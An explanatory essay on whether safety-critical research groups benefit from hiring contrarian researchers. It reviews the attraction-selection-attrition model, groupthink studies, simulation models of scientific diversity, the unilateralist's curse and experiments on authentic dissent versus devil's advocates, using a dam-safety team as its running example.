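# Recruiting Contrarian Researchers into Safety-Critical Research Groups: Benefits, Risks and Evidence

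## What a contrarian researcher is and what a safety-critical group needs

A contrarian researcher holds and acts on views that most informed colleagues reject. A safety-critical research group reaches conclusions that other people rely on to prevent serious harm. Examples include engineers who judge whether a dam will survive an earthquake and virologists who judge whether a weakened virus can still cause disease. Such a group may consider hiring a contrarian in the hope that someone outside the prevailing view will notice what its members have missed. But the contrarian may also be confidently wrong or pull the group away from its task.

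This choice arises in fields such as AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers train these systems on data and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can acquire an aim that nobody chose and that testing fails to reveal. Alignment researchers disagree about which dangers matter most, and some groups in the field formed around views that most of their peers rejected.

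### Four meanings of "contrarian"

People use "contrarian" to mean at least four things: having unusual ideas or training, being willing to voice disagreement, rejecting the group's basic premises, and having a disagreeable temperament. A person can easily have one of these traits without the others. For example, a team of four might advise a government on old dams, basing its advice on a computer model of how concrete cracks. The acoustician spent ten years recording whales, and she wants to listen for cracks with underwater microphones, which nobody in the field has tried. She accepts the cracking model, gets on with everyone and never objects in meetings. The senior engineer has orthodox training and opinions, but he will stop a meeting, courteously, to point out that a figure is wrong. The geologist thinks the cracking model is irrelevant because he believes dams fail through the rock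 beneath them. He took this theory from an old textbook and uses it in his own calculations, but he is too mild to bring it up. The statistician interrupts people and fights over credit, but she shares the group's beliefs about dams and signs whatever the others sign.

Only the geologist fits the definition of a contrarian researcher, and he is the one whose dissent the group never hears. A manager who asks for "someone contrarian" could get any of the four.

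Part of this distinction also appears in management research. In *What's the Difference?*, Harrison and Klein (2007) argued that studies of diversity at work had produced weak and inconsistent findings because researchers had lumped together different kinds of difference. They use "separation" for opposing opinions along a single scale and "variety" for differences in knowledge or experience. Their example is two eight-person teams studying how patients experience hospital treatment. In the team with separation, half the members revere descriptive, interpretive research and the other half disparage it. In the team with variety, the members come from eight backgrounds, including linguistics, economics and medical practice. Theories about separation predict conflict, low cohesion and departures, whereas theories about variety predict more creativity and better decisions. Harrison and Klein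 classified these theories without testing them, but the classification is still useful for hiring. The acoustician brings variety, while the geologist brings separation, and variety too if he knows things about rock that the others don't.

Willingness to object is different again, and it need not come from hostility. *Loyal Deviance* reports four studies supporting the view that people who identify strongly with a group may challenge its norms when they think those norms harm it. In Annual Reviews' *A Lecture in Psychology*, the psychologist Jolanda Jetten describes five motives, including disengagement and disloyalty, moral rebellion, and tangible rewards.

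Colleagues may find it hard to tell which motive a dissenter has. Loustau and Young (2026), in *Redefining Loyalty*, surveyed 89 Republicans who backed the Democrat Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election and 340 who backed Donald Trump. The Trump supporters rated the dissenters as less loyal to the party, and more likely to defect, than the dissenters rated themselves. A political party in an election year is very different from a laboratory, and the survey could not establish whose rating was correct. Still, it gives a hiring panel some reason to distrust its first impression of a dissenter's commitment, and about as much reason to distrust the dissenter's own account.

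*Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?* (2015) gives little support to the popular idea that abrasive people are more original. It reports two laboratory studies, with 201 and 291 participants. In the first, disagreeable people's ideas were generally no more original than other people's, but groups used them more. In the second, which planted confederates among the participants and varied how they responded, disagreeable people shared more original ideas only when the setting was unsupportive of novelty and the confederates also offered original ideas. The paper suggests that disagreeableness may even hamper the sharing of original ideas in a supportive setting. A group that hires for abrasiveness therefore mostly gets people who persist in getting their ideas adopted, whatever the quality of those ideas.

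### Rare failures, permanent errors and people who rely on the result

Most research groups learn that they are wrong when an experiment fails or a rival publishes conflicting results. Safety-critical groups get less of this feedback. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that if the aviation industry learns mainly from accidents, it has less to learn from as it gets better at preventing them.

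Experience takes a long time to settle a dispute about a rare failure. Suppose the dam team puts the chance that a dam of some type fails in a given year at one in a thousand, while the geologist puts it at one in a hundred. They watch ten such dams for ten years, and none fails. If the team is right, the probability of that record is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If the geologist is right, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The ten years therefore favour the team by only about 2.5 to 1, which should hardly move anyone who began with good reasons for either estimate. At that point the geologist could be right about a tenfold error and still look wrong, or he could be wrong and still believe that a failure is overdue.

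People tend to handle such thin evidence badly. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, rare events provoke wishful thinking and reliance on prior beliefs, and people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn from them. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of a physician who has rarely or never seen a particular complication and can be expected to act as if it were less likely than it is. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, add that organisations need both to agree on what a rare event meant and to interpret it correctly, and that these needs can conflict. A contrarian makes agreement harder, and whether he makes the interpretation more accurate depends on how good his judgement is. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) concludes that judging an expert's intuition requires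 asking how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its regularities. Rare failures give both the contrarian and the majority little such opportunity.

Slow feedback matters more because the group often can't undo the results of its mistakes, such as a flooded valley. The people who rely on its conclusions usually can't check them and may never learn that one member of the team had doubts. A safety-critical group therefore needs to do most of its error-correction before anyone acts on its work. Error-correction here means the processes by which a group finds and drops its own mistakes, such as review, replication, outside criticism and experiment.

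### Producing ideas and deciding which to rely on

A safety-critical research group has to produce ideas, including ideas about what could go wrong, and decide which of them are sound enough for other people to rely on.

Producing ideas and deciding which ones to use reward different traits. Suppose a researcher proposes twenty new ways of detecting damage in dams, and nineteen are useless. She has still done excellent work as a producer of ideas, because the group can discard the nineteen after some testing. But if she also decides which methods inspectors will use, and approves all twenty, she is dangerous. Stubbornness can likewise help or harm, depending on the job. An idea that everyone dislikes needs a defender until someone tests it. If she keeps defending it after the test has gone against her, and has a vote on the final report, she can push a bad conclusion through. The experiments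 on disagreeableness are a little worrying because they link the trait to groups' use of ideas without establishing whether the ideas were good enough to use.

Contrarians can be useful in the second job as well as the first. When every member of a group shares a mistaken premise, their reviews of one another's work will all miss the same fault, and a reviewer who rejects the premise may be the only one able to see it. The harm a mistaken contrarian does depends largely on the direction of the disagreement. If the geologist wrongly argues that the dams are weaker than everyone believes, the government wastes money on repairs, but if another contrarian wrongly argues that they are stronger, people drown. False alarms also do harm, especially when officials stop listening to them, but the group can usually recover from one.

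### Calibration

A safety-critical group has to know how far to trust a member who claims to be sure, because others act on the group's conclusions. Researchers are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence should be true. Suppose two researchers each declare fifty dams sound, with 90% confidence in each dam. The first is well calibrated, so about five of her dams are unsound, and the government can plan for that many. The second researcher's reports look exactly like hers, but he is right about only 30 of his dams. The other 20 are unsound, four times as many as his stated confidence implied.

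Good calibration is not enough to make estimates useful. An inspector who gave every dam in the country the same average probability of failure might be perfectly calibrated, but would be no help in choosing which to repair. A contrarian can also be well calibrated. If a researcher gives a 20% chance to each of a set of ideas that her colleagues put at 1%, and about one in five turns out to be right, her calibration is excellent and her group should want to hear from her. A contrarian who gave those same ideas a 95% chance would be dangerously overconfident.

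Ordinary experts are often overconfident too. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, the range may contain it as little as 50% of the time. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two times in three. These forecasters were experienced and received regular feedback, which researchers on rare disasters do not get. Overconfidence alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a contrarian. The group would have to show that the contrarian is more overconfident than the conventional candidate, who is probably overconfident as well.

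### Why groups grow alike

A group can end up made up of people who think alike without anyone planning it. The best-known account of how this happens is the attraction-selection-attrition model, which the psychologist Ben Schneider set out in 1987. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises it. People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations select applicants who resemble the existing staff, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave.

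Mild preferences at each stage add up, so a group can end up with very few doubters even though no one decided to exclude them. Suppose that 20 of 100 qualified people doubt the dam team's cracking model. All 80 believers apply for jobs, but only 10 of the doubters do. Interviewers hire 40% of the believers who apply and 20% of the doubters, so the team gains 32 believers and 2 doubters. Over the next few years, a quarter of the believers and one of the doubters leave, so 24 believers and 1 doubter remain. Doubters made up 20% of the qualified people but are now 4% of the staff.

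The evidence for Schneider's model has improved with time. An early test of the attraction stage, *Do People Make the Place?*, found only weak support, and an early test of attrition, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, found none. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* measured organisations several times and found that their members grew more alike, with selection contributing most. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, used German survey data from 2005 to 2017 and found that people with similar personalities join similar occupations, that people unlike their colleagues are more likely to leave, and that those who stay in similar occupations come to resemble one another. These studies all concern personality and related psychological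 needs, and Rossetti and colleagues studied occupations rather than individual employers. It is reasonable to guess that research groups filter for scientific opinion in the same way, but these studies did not test that.

If the guess is right, the prominence of selection matters because hiring is the stage a group controls most directly. But hiring one dissenter does nothing about attrition. Jackson and Chung find clear evidence that diversity at work can increase conflict and turnover, alongside evidence linking it to innovation and better strategic decisions. A group may go through the conflict and then lose the dissenter. Likeness among members also does more damage when a group is insular, meaning that it relies on its own members for hiring, review and approval. A uniform group that sends its work to hostile outside reviewers still has a way to find its mistakes.

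Groupthink, the name people often give to all this, is a more specific theory and a less well supported one. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s that highly cohesive groups tend to strive so hard for agreement that they suppress critical inquiry and make bad decisions. He was describing groups under severe stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who makes his preference known, and his examples included the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) found fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory, none of which supported the full chain of causes that Janis described. Groups did discuss less when their leaders told them to limit discussion, but few experiments found that their decisions were worse.

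Even *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that most studies had found only partial support for groupthink theory. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) is more critical. Aldag is a longtime critic of the theory, but the results he cites are hard to dismiss. In 2000, an experiment by Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two came out as predicted, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

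Psychologists had demonstrated pressure to conform before Janis wrote, but the evidence does not support the idea that closeness among colleagues is itself the problem. Aldag cites a 1986 study in which more cohesive groups showed less self-censorship and more dissent. If that finding holds for research groups, a recruit who sours relations among the members could end up as the only open dissenter because several colleagues who used to speak up have gone quiet.

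### The comparison with the next-best candidate

A group that hires a contrarian gives up the next-best candidate. Suppose the geologist, once hired and persuaded to talk, finds three serious errors in a year, and the other finalist would have found two of them. The group has gained the discovery of one error, which it must weigh against any mistakes the geologist introduced and any effect he had on his colleagues' work. Proof that dissent improves decisions would not be enough to justify hiring him, because the senior engineer also dissents while sharing all the group's premises. The story of a lone scientist who turned out to be right would not be enough either, because it leaves out the candidates nobody remembers. The evidence needs to show how hiring a person who rejects the group's prevailing views, instead of the next-best candidate, changes the group's ideas and its decisions about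 which of them to rely on.

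## Mathematical models of when variety helps a group and when it harms it

Modellers can use simulated groups to approximate an experiment that a real dam team can't run, in which one copy of the team hires the geologist, another hires the other finalist, and the two are compared. They write rules for how members form beliefs and choose what to work on, run the simulation many times, and then change one thing, such as the share of members who ignore the majority. The results can show what a contrarian's usefulness depends on, and a manager can then check whether her own group meets those conditions. Because the results follow from the modellers' rules, they can't show how often real contrarians help.

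### Recruits who know less than the people they replace

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) presents a simple model of when variety helps or harms a group. March distinguished exploration, searching for new approaches, from exploitation, improving approaches already known to work. He thought organisations tend to neglect exploration because refining a familiar method brings results sooner and more predictably.

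In March's model, reality consists of 30 facts, each of which can go one of two ways. The organisation has 50 members and a "code", which is March's word for its official beliefs, the kind of thing a real organisation puts in manuals and training courses. On each fact, the code and each member can be right, wrong or undecided. The code starts out undecided about everything, and the members start with random opinions. Two things then happen in every round:

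1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p1.
2. The code changes to match its better-informed members, meaning those who are right about more facts than the code is. For each fact, take the number of these members who disagree with the code and subtract the number who agree. If the result, k, is positive, the code switches to their majority view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k. If p2 is 0.5 and the better-informed members split seven to five against the code, k is 2 and the chance of a switch is 75%.

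Nobody in the model observes reality. Members copy the code, including its mistakes, and the code copies both the knowledge and the mistakes of its better-informed members. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, true or not, and learning stops.

March found that the organisation ended up knowing more when its members learned from the code slowly. If p1 is 0.9, a member keeps an opinion that differs from the code for about 1.1 rounds on average, but if p1 is 0.1, he keeps it for ten. Slow learning therefore gives members who are right much more time to correct the code where it is wrong. The organisation did best when members learned slowly and the code changed quickly. For any given average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group. The slow learners supplied most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no member had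 a selfish reason to learn slowly.

March then let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose opinions were random, so the recruits knew less on average than the members who left. When members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 rounds. The code already contained most of what the longer-serving members knew, so the gain came from the occasional recruit who differed from the code and happened to be right. When members learned slowly, turnover made the code less accurate.

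The recruits who improve March's organisation have adopted nearly all of the organisation's beliefs but still disagree on a point or two. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 facts. A new recruit with random opinions is right about 10 on average, so the code learns nothing from him. He differs from the code on about 20 facts. If he learns fast, after one round he has dropped about 18 of these differences and kept two. If he is right about both and the code is wrong, he now knows 26 facts, and the code can learn from him. A slow learner still differs on about 18 facts after one round and may well leave before he catches up. A recruit who kept rejecting most of a mostly correct code would never influence it.

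The case for fresh recruits gets stronger when the world changes. March ran a version in which each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then sank to the level of chance, because no one was left to disagree with outdated beliefs. Replacing about a tenth of the members each round prevented this. But March warned that the benefit would shrink considerably if the organisation picked recruits whose beliefs already resembled the code, which is roughly what the attraction-selection-attrition model predicts organisations do.

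The organisation in March's model learns only from its better-informed members and never has to work out who they are. A real team studying dams that fail once in a thousand years doesn't know which of its members are better informed. If the team revised its manual to suit whoever argued longest, recruits with random opinions would make the manual worse more often than better.

### Searching where nobody else has looked

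A maverick is a scientist who pursues work that the rest of the field avoids or dismisses. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, tried to measure what mavericks contribute. They represented a research topic as a landscape of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, which combines a research question with instruments, methods and background theories. A square's height is the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Most of the landscape is a flat plain of worthless approaches, broken by two hills, and the scientists start on the plain.

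Weisberg and Muldoon gave the scientists different rules. Followers look at the neighbouring squares that someone has already explored and move to a higher one if they can. Mavericks prefer unexplored squares and turn back when the ground falls. A control group ignores everyone else and climbs whenever it finds a slope.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks explored 90% of the two hills in 200 rounds, whereas 400 followers explored 17% in 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had also helped the followers get unstuck. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks, which favours hiring some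 contrarians.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the program's code. Followers would move to an explored square that was "at least as high" as their own, when the rule required a higher one. On the flat plain, a follower therefore stepped back and forth between the same two squares forever. The control scientists had a different fault, standing still 98% of the time on flat ground.

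With the faults repaired, ten followers found both peaks in 79% of runs and ten mavericks in 75%, while ten control scientists, who ignored everybody else, found both every time. A hundred control scientists explored 67% of the hills in 200 rounds, against 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. The control scientists therefore did best on both measures, which differs from the original conclusion. Alexander and colleagues also counted the followers' discoveries separately from the mavericks'. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% alongside 50 mavericks, so the mavericks added their own discoveries but did not help the followers make more.

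Adding 50 competent scientists of any kind would increase what the community finds, so the gain from adding mavericks should be compared with the gain from adding the next-best candidates. Weisberg and Muldoon did compare adding a maverick with adding a 401st follower, and the extra follower made no significant difference, but that follower had the same fault as the other 400.

Alexander and colleagues raised two further objections that would apply even if the program had no errors. The first is that the landscape is too easy. On a real topic, the value of one choice depends on many others, so a colleague's improvement may be useless to someone who has made different choices elsewhere. A thinner dam wall may be safe with one kind of concrete but deadly with another. When Alexander and colleagues simulated such problems in which similar combinations of choices had unrelated values, sharing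 results made no difference to how well scientists did in the end.

The second concerns mistakes. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists always see the true height of the square they stand on. If they could misjudge it, someone might record a peak as worthless, and mavericks would then stay away because the square had already been explored. This matters for safety because a team that relies on an old finding that some type of dam is sound needs someone to recheck it, and a researcher who prefers novelty may avoid that work.

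The idea of mixing scientists survived in a weaker form. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) argued that the original model favoured mavericks because of implausible assumptions, and built another in which a community benefits from mixing explorers, who look for novel discoveries, with extractors, who are more conservative. According to the 2014 preprint of the same paper, the mixture helps as long as scientists are not too inflexible in choosing new topics and too ignorant of work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more it helps. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) found benefits only when the community's problems were hard enough. Safety-critical problems are often hard, so that condition may be easy to meet. Thoma's condition is more of a problem for recruiting contrarians, because it excludes those who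 don't read their colleagues' work and won't change course.

### Fourteen possible truths

Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) tested mavericks differently in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*. Their simulated scientists try to discover which of 14 equations produced some data. In each round, the program picks a scientist at random, who proposes a rival to the current consensus equation. The program then generates new data, scores both equations against the data, and makes the better one the consensus.

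The scientists differ in what they propose. Tess suggests equations that are one variable away from the consensus. Bo keeps the consensus and adds interactions between its variables. Rey repeats the previous experiment with new data. Mave, the maverick, ignores the consensus and picks one of the 14 equations at random. A population made up almost entirely of Maves reached the true equation fastest, regardless of how complex the equation was or how noisy the data were. A population of Bos took nearly 1,600 rounds.

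Devezer and colleagues caution that the scientists in their model have no memory of earlier results, which may have exaggerated Mave's importance. Scientists who kept track of those results might search just as efficiently without Mave. They suggest that a community needs some way of getting from any equation to any other, and that Maves are one way of providing it. Their results from a version without Rey support this. In that version, every scientist occasionally proposed something outside her usual strategy. When the data were fairly clean, every population found the truth in about three to six rounds on average, and the Maves were not the fastest. A group might therefore get much of the benefit by asking its conventional members to test an unfashionable idea now and then.

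The result also depends on there being only 14 candidate equations. Mave proposes the true one about once in every 14 attempts, but with a million candidates she would need about a million attempts. Nobody can list all the ways a dam might fail, and picking among them at random would be hopeless, so a real maverick has to guess well.

A population that reaches the truth first does not necessarily stay there. Populations of Maves had a low rate of successful replication, and the time they spent on the true equation varied widely from run to run. A population with equal numbers of all four types was never the worst on any measure. This steadier performance should appeal to a group whose current consensus goes directly into an inspector's handbook.

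### Keeping an unlucky idea alive

Besides finding new ideas, a dissenter may stop a group from abandoning a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) examined this possibility in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, use only the one that looks better to them, and share their results with the colleagues they are in touch with. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, everyone who hears of them may drop the method, and then no new evidence will appear to correct the mistake.

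A team can quite easily abandon a better method after a few poor results. Suppose the usual way of detecting cracks works 50% of the time and a new way works 60% of the time, although nobody knows that yet. In ten trials, the new method has about a 17% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, and a team that judged it on those trials alone would give it up. Suppose, however, that one member began as confident in the method as if he had already seen it succeed in 18 of 30 trials. After four successes in ten, he puts its success rate at 22 out of 40, or 55%, and keeps using the method.

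The same stubbornness harms the team if he is wrong. If the new method works only 40% of the time, he will lose his enthusiasm after about 30 trials, which the team can probably tolerate. But if his opinion is as strong as if he had already seen 600 successes in 1,000 trials, he will need about 1,000 more to lose it. A useful contrarian therefore needs enough conviction to persist after a bad start, but not so much that evidence can't change his mind.

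Zollman found that limiting communication could also keep rival methods in use, because some scientists would not hear about the early failures. But he warned, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining limited communication with stubbornness makes diversity too stable and gives a worse result than either alone. An insular group of very stubborn people would have both. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise points out that whatever keeps scientists working on different things can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

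Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) then varied the model's parameters and found that limiting communication helped only when learning was difficult, with few scientists, little data, and methods of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, well-connected groups were faster and about as accurate. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that telling real scientists to communicate less would be bad advice. A team studying rare dam failures may well work under the difficult conditions, with few colleagues and few failures to learn from. But restricting its communication would also cut off outside critics, whom Zollman's model doesn't include. Keeping one stubborn but persuadable member seems a safer way to get the same benefit.

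In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on Zollman and on Weisberg and Muldoon to argue that diverse teams of AI systems will make deeper discoveries than a single very capable system. They mention the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers as an idea that a few dissenters kept alive. They also rely on a theorem by Hong and Page (2004), which they take to show that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on sufficiently difficult problems. But Hong and Page's problem-solvers differ only in how they search, and all agree about which of two solutions is better. They resemble the acoustician, who accepts the cracking model and wants to try microphones, much more than the geologist, who thinks the team is measuring the wrong thing.

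### More breakthroughs and more disasters

A contrarian's ideas may be worse on average than a conventional candidate's but more likely to include a brilliant one. March examined this kind of trade-off in a second model, of competing organisations. When many organisations compete to come first, as laboratories do when racing for a prize, unpredictable results can matter more than good average results, because only an exceptional result wins. Unpredictability is a handicap when the aim is to avoid coming last, and a team certifying dams is much closer to that situation.

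Suppose the dam team runs five independent projects and scores the results so that 0 is typical, anything above +2 is a breakthrough and anything below −2 is a dangerous mistake. Scores for ordinary projects follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each project has a 2.3% chance of a breakthrough and the same chance of a dangerous mistake. The chance of at least one breakthrough among the five is 1 − 0.97725^5, or about 11%, and the chance of at least one dangerous mistake is the same.

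The team now gives one of the five projects to a contrarian, whose results have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. His project has a 15.9% chance of a breakthrough and a 36.9% chance of a dangerous mistake. For the team as a whole:

- The chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − (0.97725^4 × 0.8413), or about 23%.
- The chance of at least one dangerous mistake is 1 − (0.97725^4 × 0.6306), or about 42%.

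The contrarian roughly doubles the dam team's chance of a breakthrough but nearly quadruples its chance of a dangerous mistake. An investor who can walk away from failures might be delighted with him, but the team should be only if it can catch the mistakes. If reviewers stop nine in ten dangerous mistakes and no breakthroughs, the chance that a dangerous mistake reaches the inspectors is about 4.6%, compared with 1.1% without him.

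A contrarian who is somewhat erratic and somewhat worse than average adds risk without making a breakthrough more likely. If his results average −1, their standard deviation must exceed 1.5 before he is more likely than a conventional colleague to produce a breakthrough. At exactly 1.5, the team's chance of a breakthrough stays at 11%, while its chance of a dangerous mistake rises to 32%.

### Averaging in an extreme estimate

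Many groups have to produce a single number, such as the chance that a dam will fail in the next 50 years. If they average their members' estimates, an exact identity shows what disagreement does to the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. The identity requires no assumptions about people, because for any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. This rule applies to the members' errors, which have the same variance as their estimates. Rearranging it shows that the squared error of the average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates.

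A person who adds variance increases the amount the identity subtracts but usually adds error too, so the identity does not prove that disagreement makes a group more accurate. Suppose four members each put the chance of failure at 0.10 and a contrarian puts it at 0.60. Including the contrarian raises the average from 0.10 to 0.20, which improves it only if the true chance is above 0.15, the halfway point between the two averages.

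The table shows what happens for two possible truths.

| | Truth is 0.30 | Truth is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the average without the contrarian | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Average squared error with him | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Variance of the estimates with him | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Squared error of the average with him | 0.01 | 0.0225 |

The variance is the same in both columns, but hiring the contrarian cuts the squared error by three quarters in one and multiplies it by nine in the other. If the other finalist would also have said 0.10, hiring her would have left the average at 0.10, so the contrarian is the better choice only if the true value is above 0.15.

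A contrarian can be worth hiring even if he is much less accurate than his colleagues, provided that they err in the other direction and his estimate gets only a fifth of the weight. If the truth is 0.16, for example, he is off by 0.44 and they are off by only 0.06, yet he still improves the average. If he is so forceful that the team gives his estimate half the weight, the average becomes 0.35, and he helps only if the truth is above 0.225. The team can protect itself by taking the median, the middle estimate, which would stay at 0.10 whatever he said, but then it would also learn nothing from him.

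### Who may act on a judgement

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine vaccine researchers who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it would be too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and, meaning well, mentions it at a conference. The details soon spread widely. When any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about an action effectively decides whether it happens, and a larger group is more likely to have a member who is badly mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

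Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so the group should not take it. Each of five members estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and favours the action if the estimate is positive. Each member has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring it. If any member can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8413^5, or about 58%. If a contrarian whose error has a standard deviation of 3 replaces one member, the contrarian has a 36.9% chance of wrongly favouring the action, and the chance that someone acts rises to 68%.

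| Rule | Five ordinary members | Four ordinary members and the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may act | 58% | 68% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 5% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The decision rule can affect the risk more than hiring the contrarian does. Hiring him raises the risk by 10 percentage points under the loosest rule, which lets each member act alone, and by about two points under majority vote. Switching from the loosest rule to majority vote lowers the risk by at least 55 points, whoever is on the team. A group that hires the contrarian and votes is therefore far safer than one that leaves him out and lets everyone act alone.

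Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one member's mistake can block a good action. If the action has a true value of +1, five ordinary members will all agree to it only 42% of the time, and this falls to 32% when the group includes the contrarian. Bostrom and colleagues treat a lone veto as another form of the unilateralist's curse. A veto can also kill people when doing nothing is dangerous, for example if it stops a group from emptying a reservoir behind a cracked dam.

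Bostrom and colleagues summarize one of their remedies as "comply in action, defy in thought." A member keeps his own opinion and argues for it, but defers to the group on whether to act. This suits a group that wants a contrarian's ideas without giving him the power to carry them out. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a good deal of progress came from people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries, but reply that these successes may simply be more memorable than the failures. They also allow that where people are already too deferential, a little unilateral action may bring a group closer to the right amount of deference. They suspect that scientists have become less deferential since the Enlightenment, which would make the unilateralist's curse more dangerous now.

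The figures for majority vote depend heavily on the members making independent errors, and members who share a premise won't. In the extreme case, the four ordinary members always make the same error. Their four votes then amount to one, and a majority will approve the bad action 16% of the time instead of 3%. Adding a fifth member who thinks as they do changes nothing under any of the rules. The effect of adding a contrarian depends on the rule. If he may act alone, the risk rises to 47%. Under majority vote it stays at 16%, because the others always outvote him. If the group may act only when he agrees, it falls to 6%, even though his judgement is much less precise than theirs. However, requiring his agreement also reduces the chance that an action with a true value of +1 goes ahead, from 84% to 53%.

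This is the best argument for a contrarian that these models offer a safety-critical group, but it applies to a rather narrow arrangement, in which a uniform team is considering an action that nobody can undo and a dissenter can delay the action but can't take it himself. His errors must also be independent of his colleagues' errors. The calculation leaves out the bias of a contrarian who reliably favours bold action, or who reliably opposes whatever the majority wants.

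### What the models leave out

In these models, colleagues follow the same rules after a contrarian arrives as before. Nobody gets annoyed, goes quiet, resigns, or agrees with the contrarian just to end a meeting, so the models can't capture the conflict and turnover that Jackson and Chung found in real workplaces. The models also leave out the time people spend answering bad arguments. Weisberg and Muldoon say explicitly that research in their model costs nothing.

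The models also assume that the truth is fairly easy to discover. March's organisation learns only from people who know more than it does, Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists see the real value of whatever they try, and Devezer's get new data every round. Zollman's scientists can be unlucky, but they could still find out which method is better by continuing to test it. A team that waits decades for a dam to fail has to judge the contrarian mainly on his reasoning, which no one in these simulations has to do.

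Finally, the calculations about voting assume that people accept the result. A member who loses a vote can leak the finding, or resign and pursue the project elsewhere, as some researchers did when they left the research group Epoch AI in 2025 to found a company. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for denying a nation a vote on a climate project if it intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. A research group would have to find out before hiring whether a candidate is likely to do the same.

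## Dissent in teams: experiments and workplace studies

Studies of real people can show some of what the models leave out, such as how colleagues react to someone who keeps disagreeing with them. Psychologists have run experiments in which strangers meet in small groups for an hour or two and the experimenter controls who disagrees with whom. The results mostly suggest that dissent is useful. Management researchers, however, have surveyed existing teams about how much their members disagree, and have mostly found that teams with more conflict perform worse.

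### Authentic dissent and devil's advocates

A group that wants disagreement can get it without hiring anyone, by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view whatever their own opinion. Some intelligence services do this. If assigned dissent worked as well as authentic dissent (disagreement voiced by someone who believes it), a group could have the benefits of a contrarian without the risks of recruiting one.

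The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that playing devil's advocate works as well as sincere dissent. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that compared them. In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. The messages each participant saw were actually scripted. Two of the other three group members appeared to agree with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award out of conviction, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments.

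The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the opinion they already held, as if hearing the other side had reassured them.

In the second experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who typed from a script. The experimenters compared an authentic dissenter with three devil's advocates. Participants didn't know the first one's own opinion, knew that the second was arguing against hers, and knew that the third believed what she was arguing. They were then asked for as many solutions as they could think of. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter proposed more than the others and scored higher on a measure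 of creativity that combined the number of solutions with their quality. The devil's advocate who believed her own case was no more effective than the other two, although she differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to take the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind. Her account gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

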